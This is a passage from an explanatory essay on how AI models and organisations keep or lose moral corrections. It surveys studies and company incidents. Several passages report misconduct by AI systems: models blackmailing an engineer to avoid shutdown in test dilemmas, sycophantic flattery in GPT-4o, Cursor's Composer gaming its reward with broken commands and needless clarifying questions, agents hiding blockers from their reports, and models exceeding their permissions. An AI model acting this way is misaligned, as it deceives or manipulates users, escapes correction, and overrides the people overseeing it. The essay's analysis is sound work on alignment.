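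Moral corrections often face this problem, because the person wronged may not be the user. Tom wasn't in the conversation when the assistant wrote about his treatment. If Maria had sent the email without noticing the disclosure, she might have thanked the assistant for a tactful explanation, and that night's training would have made another disclosure more likely. A user who benefits from the wrong, like the manager who wants to know which applicant is pregnant, is an even worse source of feedback. A judge of moral lessons therefore needs some information from the people affected, or from someone who can look into the case for them.

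Even correct lessons had side effects when they were unbalanced. The 1.7-billion-weight models that learned from true outcomes got 72% of their lessons from airline tasks. Their success rate on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but their success rate on telecom tasks, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were three lives and the tests were small. Still, an assistant that Maria corrects almost entirely about health might become more careful about illness and less careful elsewhere.

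Kongsilp invented the shopping users and tested only small models. A larger model might judge its own work better, but it still couldn't learn from complaints if nobody was in a position to make them.

### Defaults and conditional changes

Kongsilp's judges decide whether an attempt is worth imitating. Li and colleagues also try to decide how widely a correction should apply, using the categories Fix, Spec and Null. Their system, SLIFT, has two adapters on the same frozen model so that a change suited to one kind of request doesn't become the default for all requests.

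The frozen model first splits a user's message into separate points and sorts them. An adapter called the Generalist learns from the Fixes. At each position in the earlier reply, training compares three sets of probabilities for the next piece of text. The Generalist produces p_G, the original model produces p_H when the Fix is in its context, and it produces p_B when the Fix is absent. Training lowers the average of

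D(p_G ‖ p_H) + λ D(p_G ‖ p_B),

where D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term moves the Generalist towards the corrected behaviour. The second keeps it near the original behaviour, and λ sets the balance between them.

After the words "the report will be late because" in Maria's first draft, the original model may go on to mention Tom. With her correction in context, it would probably write something less specific, and the Generalist learns to do the same without the correction in context. Training on a complete rewritten email would also have taught the model the email's length and layout, which Maria never complained about.

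The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's reply, then either leaves the reply alone or suggests a change for the Generalist to make. If Maria likes a warmer tone with long-standing clients, the Specialist can suggest it only for emails to them.

Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks of user feedback, neither specifically about morals. For moral correction, the sorting could lose the most important part of the message. The system labels a point Null if it doesn't describe a property of the requested text. If it separates Maria's demand ("Leave out the illness") from her reason ("Tom told me in confidence"), it could train on the demand and discard the reason, because the reason doesn't describe such a property.

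The sorting also relies on the judgement of the model that made the mistake. If the model doesn't identify mentioning the chemotherapy as wrong, it might classify her objection as a matter of taste and file it as a Spec.

### Updates that teach knowledge and skill

Two recent methods go further in letting a model change its own weights, but their experiments tested knowledge and skill, not morals. Behrouz and colleagues propose a periodic "sleep" phase, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented to a wider audience in October 2026. The first stage transfers what the model's faster-changing parts have recently learned to newly activated weights in its slower-changing parts. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material and trains on it.

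In one test, models answered questions about a passage that was no longer in context. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.9% with the full method, but only to 35.7% without dreaming. In another test, a model learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three rounds of consolidation, it did nearly as well on both as when it had learned each separately. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its gains.

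Dreaming could suit moral lessons, since a model could turn Maria's complaint into practice cases about divorces, debts and job applications. But the model would have to understand why she complained to write good cases. If it thought the lesson was about illness, it would write more emails about illness, and training on them would reinforce its mistake.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights and its graded answers on mathematics problems. It could run code and test its changes but not use gradients. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, largely because fewer answers hit the length limit. Two smaller models in the same family made random changes and could no longer solve the problems at all.

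This model did some of the correcting that parents hope a child will take over. It looked for the cause of its failures, tried a remedy and withdrew edits that didn't help. But each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The model could also check its edits against graded answers, which don't exist for questions such as whether an email betrayed a confidence. In Maria's case, it would be testing its edit against its own view of what counts as a betrayal.

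### Editing a single moral judgement

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tried to change one moral judgement at a time. For example, they edited a model so that it would complete a sentence about cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They chose odd judgements, reasoning that a method able to overcome the model's usual answer could also make the changes people want. Their dataset has more than 1,200 such edits, and most of the experiments used GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019.

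Adapters worked best. A model edited with them gave the new judgement every time for the original sentence, and scored 0.86 out of 1 when the researchers reworded the action and 0.93 when they reworded the verb. Another method, ROME, makes a small change in one layer of the network. It also succeeded on the original sentence but scored only 0.27 when the researchers reworded the action. ROME ties the edit to a particular phrase, so an edited model may call "cheating on an exam" creative but "committing academic dishonesty" dishonest.

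Rewording is an easy test of transfer because the case stays the same. Maria's lesson has to carry over to a divorce hearing, a different case where the same reason applies. The edits also changed how the model completes a sentence, and a model that completes "sharing a colleague's diagnosis shows" with "disrespect" could still share the diagnosis in an email.

The check for unwanted effects was weak too. Ripa and Davies measured how far the probability of a word changed in neighbouring cases, and the average change was below 0.003 for every method. But when a word is unlikely, even a large relative change in its probability is tiny on this measure. If the probability of "creativity" rose from 0.0001 to 0.0010 (invented figures), the word would be ten times as likely, but the measured change would be only 0.0009. Ripa and Davies call their evaluation of unwanted effects limited.

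### Training on reasons

The best evidence on moral conduct comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gives the model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it through wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

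The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant had declined to do wrong. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new replies with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in these replies, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

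This method resembles the Generalist's training, since the model learns to do without an instruction what it had done with one. Examples of good conduct alone taught the model surprisingly little, and it improved much more when the examples came with reasons. This comparison also bears on Gogoshin's claim that blame works by conditioning behaviour. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut the sets to 8,000 examples each. However, the replies with reasons may have been better in other ways, and the reasons a model writes aren't necessarily the ones that produce its conduct.

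In another training set, users faced the dilemmas instead of the assistant. They asked for advice about situations in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers. Training on this set improved the model's behavior as much as training on a set of assistant dilemmas 28 times its size. The model applied what it learned from advising others to its own behavior, which is the kind of transfer Maria would want.

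The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of cases.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test also gave a misleading picture of progress, because it lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving results in separate audits of other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who both trained and tested a model on emails about chemotherapy could likewise mistake a better test score for broader improvement.

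Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gains from the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. This is good evidence of robustness, but that round was also meant to make the model less harmful, so its gradients probably pointed in much the same direction as those from training on the documents. Later training for something unrelated, or for pleasing users, would be a harder test, as the results of *Privacy Collapse* suggest.

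### Character training in narrow contexts

The success of the advice set may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement rests on experience at the company rather than on a single experiment, but the people making it have good access to the evidence.

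Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on larger models, in longer simulated conversations, and on a benchmark Claude had not used to develop them. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers who each had up to eight hours.

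The two findings are compatible. Claude could try one method after another on failures that public benchmarks already measured, and the researchers report how the strongest methods performed. Lindsey describes broader attempts to give a model a character, where success is harder to define and measure. Maria's lesson falls between these cases. Researchers can count how often an assistant reveals a diagnosis, but it is harder to list every way it could betray a confidence.

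### Results on the four tests

The table scores each piece of evidence on persistence, transfer, scope and robustness. A dash means the work provides little or no evidence on that test.

| Evidence | Persistence | Transfer | Scope | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kongsilp, shopping and customer service | Good for two weeks with a careful judge, poor by day 60 | Good for new requests of the same kind | Poor where airline lessons went with worse telecom results | Poor, since one night of bad lessons could ruin a model |
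| Li and colleagues, user feedback | Good, since the adapters keep the change | Promising on two benchmarks | Promising by design | – |
| Behrouz and colleagues, facts and languages | Good | Good for new questions about the same passage | – | Good when the model learns a second language |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Good within an edited copy, but edits do not build up | Good for new problems | – | – |
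| Ripa and Davies, moral judgements | Good | Good for rewording, with no evidence on new cases | Apparently good, but the test was weak | – |
| Kutasov and colleagues, refusals alone | Modest | Poor in separate audits | – | – |
| Kutasov and colleagues, training with reasons | Good | Good, especially from advice to conduct | – | Good under temptation, and gains from documents survived later training |
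| Lindsey, character training | – | Often poor | – | – |

The largest gap in the evidence on moral correction is scope, meaning whether a model applies a correction only where it should. Tests that count only misconduct can give better scores to a model that has become too cautious. A fair test would include cases where the model should share information, such as Maria's nut allergy, and would count each refusal as an error.

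The experiments that learned from users' reactions mostly taught ordinary tasks, while the successful moral training used material that a developer had designed and a model had written and revised. A developer could still use a complaint like Maria's to generate many requests for advice about things told in confidence, have a model explain what to do in each case and why, and train on the answers. Her complaint would supply the subject, but much of the reasoning would come from the developer's model. Before any of this, someone at the company would have to notice the complaint and decide that she was right.

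## How AI companies use corrections in practice

Maria can tell the assistant what it did wrong, as she did over Tom's treatment, or press the thumbs-down button under the draft and perhaps add a comment. Either way, her complaint reaches the company almost at once. It must then pass through several more steps before it can change a later model, and her reason for complaining can be lost at most of these steps.

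### From the chat window to a new model

A company first needs permission to train on what a user wrote. In 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched off a setting, and it excluded business accounts by default. If a user who had opted out pressed a rating button, OpenAI could still train on that conversation. That year, Anthropic asked users on its personal plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. If they agreed, it would keep the chats for up to five years. Otherwise, it would normally delete them within 30 days.

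Maria writes to clients at work, and if her employer supplies the account, her message explaining that Tom had shared his diagnosis in confidence will probably never be used for training. If it is, Tom has no say, because the setting that controls training is on Maria's account, even though the diagnosis is his. Training on the exchange would disclose his diagnosis again, this time to the developer. Anthropic said that it filtered or obscured sensitive data before training. Such a filter protects Tom, but it could also remove the disclosure from the text and leave the trainers with a complaint about something they can't see.

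Companies publish very little about how they sort complaints. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so staff could have read only a small fraction of what people wrote, and software presumably did most of the grouping. Depending on the categories, Maria's complaint might count as one about privacy, which is close to what she meant, or as one about tone or inaccuracy, which is not.

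The training step is better documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, engineers took a base model and trained it on ideal replies written by people or by other models. They then trained it further with several rewards, based on whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

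Someone could preserve Maria's reason at this step by writing an ideal reply with it in mind or by changing the Model Spec because of it. A reward based on ratings loses her reason, because her thumbs-down counts the same as one from the manager whose assistant refused to say which applicant is pregnant.

OpenAI then ran automated tests of each candidate model's skills and personality, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. Finally, a small share of users received the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. OpenAI judged the results by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how much they used the product. Users' approval could therefore influence both a model's training and the decision to release it.

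Companies can also turn user complaints into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, both have a section on performance in cases that users had flagged. The September card places these cases under hallucinations, meaning false statements, so they seem to concern facts more than morals. But tests would suit a moral lesson better than a reward does, because a set of them could include Tom's email, Aisha's calendar invitation and the note to the caterer, and so check transfer and scope as well as the original mistake.

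All this takes weeks or months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or one about every ten weeks. It published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the one on GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 75 days later. Users who complain about one release usually have to wait for another to see a change. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement and describes users' reactions to the model as mostly negative.

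Companies rarely publish what a given complaint changed, so outsiders cannot follow a single complaint through these steps. The best evidence comes from cases where the process failed publicly and the company had to explain what happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback and memory and to bring in fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

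The new model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see from user feedback and internal measurements that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

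OpenAI first said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it gave its early assessment that the changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025), who had criticised the first statement as thin, likened the longer account to a good report on a service outage.

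A small calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose training scores each reply by

R = (1 − w)Q + wA,

where Q is the main reward, A is users' approval and w is the weight that approval gets. Say a frank reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on Q, and the flattering reply scores 0.4 higher on A. Training favours the frank reply as long as 0.2(1 − w) is greater than 0.4w, which means as long as w is below one third. Now let w start at 0.15, and let two teams each make a change that raises it by 0.1. Either change alone brings w to 0.25, and frankness still wins. Both together bring it to 0.35, and training begins to reward flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI combined more signals than two, but the switch doesn't need a large change in any one of them.

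The tests before launch didn't stop the update. The new model did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. But the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward had trained the model to get. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

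User approval was an even worse substitute for moral correction with GPT-4o than with Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked the model for failures they couldn't see. GPT-4o's users could see the faulty reply and still like it. For example, a man told he is right to be furious with his sister will tend to press thumbs-up, and his sister can't rate the reply.

OpenAI's first plan was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when users come to regret advice, as the man might a month later when his sister isn't speaking to him. It wouldn't help people the user never thinks about again. In its longer account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgement of people who try out a model, and treat faults of behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the ratings are good. OpenAI would then be judging whether a reply is wrong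 by a stated standard, which is much closer to Maria's kind of complaint than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it restored the previous version with its original weights and whatever sycophantic tendencies it already had. This also removed any real improvements the update had brought. The model therefore learned nothing from the withdrawal, though the company may have.

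### Products that retrain on live use

Microsoft had a worse experience in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations with the public, on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, sometimes by asking it to repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Meta tried a more careful design with BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. People who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason from a short list, such as that the reply was rude or off-topic. Meta collected the answers for later training and worked on ways to discount users who were trying to corrupt the bot. A label such as "rude" records more of a complaint than a thumbs-down alone, but the list had no option for a complaint like Maria's about confidences.

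Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, now retrains its model Composer on live use several times a day. Composer edits code and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, checks that the new version hasn't lost skills, and releases it if the tests go well.

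Cursor first used the method on Tab, its feature for completing code as the programmer types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an outside reconstruction of that kind of system, shows that it needs little human judgement. The software records an acceptance if the programmer presses the Tab key, and a rejection if the programmer types something else or ten seconds pass without a press. It records the same rejection whether the programmer objected to writing patients' names to a log, wanted a shorter variable name, or was answering the phone.

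Composer gets richer feedback because people also write to it. In an A/B test, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they came from real use rather than a benchmark. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions to make progress. Even a well-founded complaint from one programmer therefore has almost no effect by itself.

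The model also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor at first threw out any training example in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the reward. An email assistant trained on complaints about disclosure could similarly learn to question Maria about every message until she gave up and wrote it herself. This would prevent further disclosures by the assistant without teaching it anything about confidences.

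Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better. The argument is fairly strong for code, which often fails visibly within the hour. It is weaker for the GPT-4o case, where real users rewarded the fault, and for wrongs done to people outside the conversation. In both of Cursor's examples, users' reactions had pushed the model in the wrong direction, and it was the engineers who worked out what the model was doing and why that was wrong.

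Even so, Cursor's process repeatedly updates the same weights, so lessons can accumulate in one model, as they do in a child. Later training cycles can also erase lessons that the tests don't cover. Cursor is considering versions of Composer adapted to single organisations. Each version would receive far fewer complaints, so each complaint could have more influence on its training.

### Memory for one user

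A saved note avoids most of these steps. If Maria's assistant writes down the lesson, it can apply it the next morning without anyone at the company having to agree with her first.

The main products differ in how much of this memory the user can see. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past chats even if nothing from them was saved as a memory. The memory Anthropic gave Claude in the autumn of 2025 was a summary that users could read and edit, with a separate summary for each project. A user can correct an overbroad note more easily if she can read it. For someone like Maria, separate summaries would help keep Tom's diagnosis out of her work for other clients, but they would also keep the lesson out.

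Agents need notes even within a single task if it is long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with an experimental feature in Codex, its coding agent, that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when a task involves more text than it can read at once. Without a feature like this, a correction given in the morning could drop out of the agent's context by the afternoon, before the task is finished.

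Personal agents make a bad note more dangerous. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI's Dots can send email and buy things on their own initiative through the accounts a user connects. Maria caught the disclosure about Tom because the assistant showed her a draft. If an agent had sent the email itself, she could not have corrected it before the client read it.

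Notes of this kind stay with one account. A colleague's assistant doesn't have Maria's rule, and it may make the same mistake about Tom that afternoon. A personal memory can also work against behavior that the company has tried to train into the model for all users. For example, a record of a user's opinions gives a model more to agree with, and OpenAI saw cases in which memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened widely.

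### Correction by instruction in Codex

With GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI took the quicker route of adding instructions. Its two new models, Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention a known obstacle, such as a missing file, when they reported on their work, according to the company's safety report as described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the added instructions, used in Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

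Suppose an accountant asks an agent to total the expenses in twelve files, and one file won't open. If the agent returns the total of the other eleven without saying so, it misleads the accountant, even if every figure in its report is accurate. This is a moral fault, at least in a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) treats such behaviour as a matter of honesty and has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops work.

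Such instructions work much like an employer's standing policy, and the company can add them much faster than it can complete a training run. As in the audit by Lyu and colleagues, once the context stated a standard, the models could act on it even though they didn't follow it by default.

The remedy works only where the instructions are used. A company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 has to write its own instructions, and it may not know that it needs them. Even Codex users may not all have the same ones. The app includes a set of instructions for each model, and sayan-oai notes in *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* that one stable version still contained the older set for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had refreshed it. A developer had to prepare a separate update for that version. Until people installed it, two programmers using the same model could have worked with agents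 that had been corrected differently.

OpenAI found the fault through its own tests and wrote the instructions to correct it. Nothing suggests that users' complaints prompted them. The episode is therefore good evidence that instructions can correct a model's conduct, but it provides no evidence that a user's reproach does.

### When a new model replaces the old one

What a model learns from correction does not automatically pass to its successor. According to OpenAI, each GPT-4o update involved new training on top of a base model, so a correction carried over to the next version only if engineers used the same examples or rewards again. Users saw the same model name after each update.

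Saved notes and instructions do carry over, but they can outlast the fault they were meant to correct. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests developers revisit old prompts asking for concise answers, because the new model already writes concisely. An instruction written to shorten a wordy model's answers might make a concise model's answers too short to be helpful. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* also advises programmers to review their saved instructions when they change models, partly to avoid filling the context with text that no longer helps.

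The same could happen to a moral instruction. If Maria had rewritten her note in increasingly strong terms because her old assistant often ignored it, a new model that follows instructions closely might apply it far too widely. To revise the note well, she would need to remember its purpose, which a note containing only the rule doesn't explain.

Tests carry over best from one model to the next. OpenAI reran attacks that had got past earlier models' safeguards to make sure that GPT-6 Astra resisted them. It also built a new test from an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to see whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. The earlier model would have had no memory of the incident, but OpenAI could still use it to judge the next one. According to OpenAI, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded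 its permissions in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A test preserves a standard but doesn't make new models meet it. "Blocker Deception" was already on the list of tests that OpenAI published in October 2026, yet the models it released in November still failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI learned from the tests that the new weights lacked something the old ones had, and it then had to make the correction again by another method. If Maria's complaint had become such a test, a new model that revealed Tom's treatment would fail it before any customer used it. Someone at the company would still have to know why the test was there and care about the result.

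## What studies of companies show about keeping and losing lessons

The person who decides years from now whether a test about confidences still matters may never have heard of Maria. Corporate memory consists of the policies, records, routines and roles through which a company keeps a lesson when its staff change. Companies lose lessons, as models do, often while the written version is still on file.

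### A lesson that no current employee learned

Suppose Priya, who works for the assistant's developer, reads Maria's complaint and agrees with it. She writes a set of test emails. Her manager adds a rule to the release policy that if a model reveals a confidence in the tests, a senior reviewer must look at the failure before the company can release the model. Five years later, both have left. Daniel, who joined in the spring, runs the tests on a new model, sees it fail and stops the release. The company still acts on the lesson from Maria's complaint, although nobody who works there now learned it from her.

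The philosopher Peter French's account explains why Daniel's decision is also the company's. French argued that companies are moral agents because they have a corporate internal decision structure, which combines a chart of roles and responsibilities with policies on how to make decisions (Courtenage, 2023, *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*). Daniel's role gave him the authority to run the tests, and the policy determined what a failure meant. Someone else in the same role, following the same policy, would have stopped the release too. Courtenage adds that a company can have its own concept of harm, because its members write that concept into policies and then use those policies to compare options.

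French's structure leaves out much of what a company knows. In 1991, the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed five places inside an organisation that can retain its past, along with archives outside it. The first is people's memories, though the company loses Priya's when she leaves. Culture can hold the lesson if engineers tell new colleagues the story of the chemotherapy email. Procedures can hold it if staff have to test for confidences before releasing a model, and roles can hold it if the company creates a post for a privacy reviewer. The fifth place is the workplace, by which Walsh and Ungson meant physical surroundings. A software company's nearest equivalent might be a release tool that won't run until the model passes the tests. Outside the company, former employees, regulators and newspapers may keep their own accounts.

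These places keep different parts of the lesson. Priya knows the reason for the rule but takes that knowledge with her when she leaves. The block in the release tool remains, but a new manager who can't tell what it is for may ask someone to remove it.

### How fast practical knowledge fades

A company can lose practical knowledge without anyone deleting a file. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated how fast this happens in a 1990 study of the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. The yards generally needed less labour per ship as they gained experience. If they forgot nothing, a ship finished a year ago would help as much as one finished last month. The researchers allowed older experience to count for less by modelling a yard's knowledge K as

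Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ,

where qₜ is the output in month t and λ is the share of earlier knowledge that survives the month.

With λ at 0.75, one of their estimates, a yard keeps 75% of its knowledge each month, so a year after it stopped building it would have about 3% left. A yard that kept building at a steady rate would never hold more knowledge than the equivalent of four months' output. Peter Thompson re-examined the shipyards in 2007 and found much slower forgetting. If the loss were 5% a month, for example, about 54% would remain after a year.

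In this model, only practice replaces lost knowledge, however quickly it is lost. Shipyard workers weld every day, so practice maintains that skill, but it doesn't maintain lessons about rare events, including many moral lessons. If AI models fail Priya's tests only once every three years, few employees will ever have dealt with a failure.

### Whether organisations learn from failure

Organisations might retain lessons from failures longer than lessons from routine work. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, and separated the effects of past failures from those of past successes. Organisations' launches became more likely to succeed as their failures accumulated, and they learned more from failures than from successes. What they learned from failures also faded more slowly. If the same holds for AI systems,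 it would favour moral correction, which also starts from something that went wrong.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the method behind this result and others like it. In its basic form, the method fits the equation

Fₜ = α + β₁Sₜ₋₁ + β₂Nₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Here Fₜ is 1 if attempt t fails and 0 if it succeeds, S and N count the organisation's earlier successes and failures, and eₜ stands for chance. A negative β₂ means failure becomes less likely as past failures add up, which looks like learning.

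The researchers applied this method to random data in which every attempt had the same small chance of failing, so there was no learning to find. The method still found significant effects far more often than it should have, partly because of how it counts past successes and failures. After the third failure, for example, every attempt succeeds until the fourth failure, so that failure comes when the count of successes is highest for that stretch. The same is true of every stretch that ends in a failure, which makes past successes seem to raise the risk. But the true risk never changes and both counts grow over time, so the equation can fit a constant risk only if past failures seem to lower it.

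Real records of liver transplants showed a similar pattern. Past deaths seemed to make later deaths less likely, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data with the same structure. The researchers then ran a simpler test of whether a patient's death within a day of surgery was followed by a lower risk for the next patient at that centre. Across more than 111,000 transplants, the next patient's risk was about 0.8 percentage points higher after such a death, against an average of about 1%.

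A centre going through a bad spell could produce that result even if its surgeons were learning, and a lesson that takes months to become a new procedure wouldn't show up in the next few operations. The transplant data therefore don't prove that organisations fail to learn. The criticism doesn't refute Madsen and Desai, since their analysis may differ from the basic form, but their result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

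### Attention that drifts after a serious error

An organisation can stop acting on a lesson it still knows. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error shifts an organisation's focus towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. As this effect weakens over time, the other aims regain priority and the organisation becomes prone to another error. They developed this theory from the accidents that destroyed NASA's space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. The results supported the theory.

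The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) presents these cycles as common to organisations in all industries, but a test on drug companies can't support a claim that broad. In the simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* (2024), the time an organisation takes to respond to a serious error affects how well it learns in later cycles.

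On this theory, companies forget mainly because people start paying attention to other things, even if a drug company, for example, still has every report it wrote after the error. Something similar happens when a developer trains a model to be warmer and weakens an earlier lesson about keeping confidences, although managers can notice such a trade-off and choose differently. If AI developers go through the same cycle, Priya's tests will matter most several years after the complaint, because her colleagues would probably be careful anyway in the first few months.

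### Columbia and the lessons of Challenger

NASA is a government agency, but its structure of roles, rules and contractors is similar to a company's. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a booster joint. The rubber O-rings that sealed these joints had eroded on earlier flights. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger.

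NASA made many of the changes the Challenger inquiry recommended, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that management later undid them. Under pressure to cut costs, the agency gave more work to contractors while reducing the staff who oversaw them. The Challenger inquiry had also recommended putting a senior official in charge of carrying out safety work. By 2003 NASA had a senior safety official, but the job covered only policy, advice, coordination and budgets.

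The foam problem developed the same way as the O-ring problem. The shuttle's designers had expected neither O-ring damage nor foam strikes, so the first occurrence of each should have been a warning. When no disaster followed, engineers classed the damage as tolerable, and each safe landing became a reason to accept more of it. After Challenger, NASA began labelling problems within its past experience "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Staff came to put foam strikes in this category, so the strikes got less attention. NASA never lost another shuttle to its O-rings, so the lesson persisted in that narrow sense, but it did not transfer to the foam.

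Written records didn't help much. NASA kept lessons in a database called the Lessons Learned Information System. A year before the Columbia accident, the US General Accounting Office (GAO, 2002), which audits government agencies for Congress, reported that many of NASA's programme and project managers had not submitted any lessons to it, and that most could not identify a lesson that had helped their own programme or project. The accident's investigators later found that senior safety managers didn't use the database when making decisions.

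NASA also failed to use what experienced people knew. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage. Boeing, a contractor, had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. An assessment in October 2002 had predicted that such moves would make shuttle missions riskier. This flight was the first on which the Houston team worked without guidance from California. The foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects Crater could properly handle, but nobody asked the old team for help.

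The investigators also thought that the many changes after Challenger had encouraged people to believe the system was safe. A user who sees that her assistant has saved a note could become overconfident for the same reason.

### A door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concluded that the four bolts securing the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

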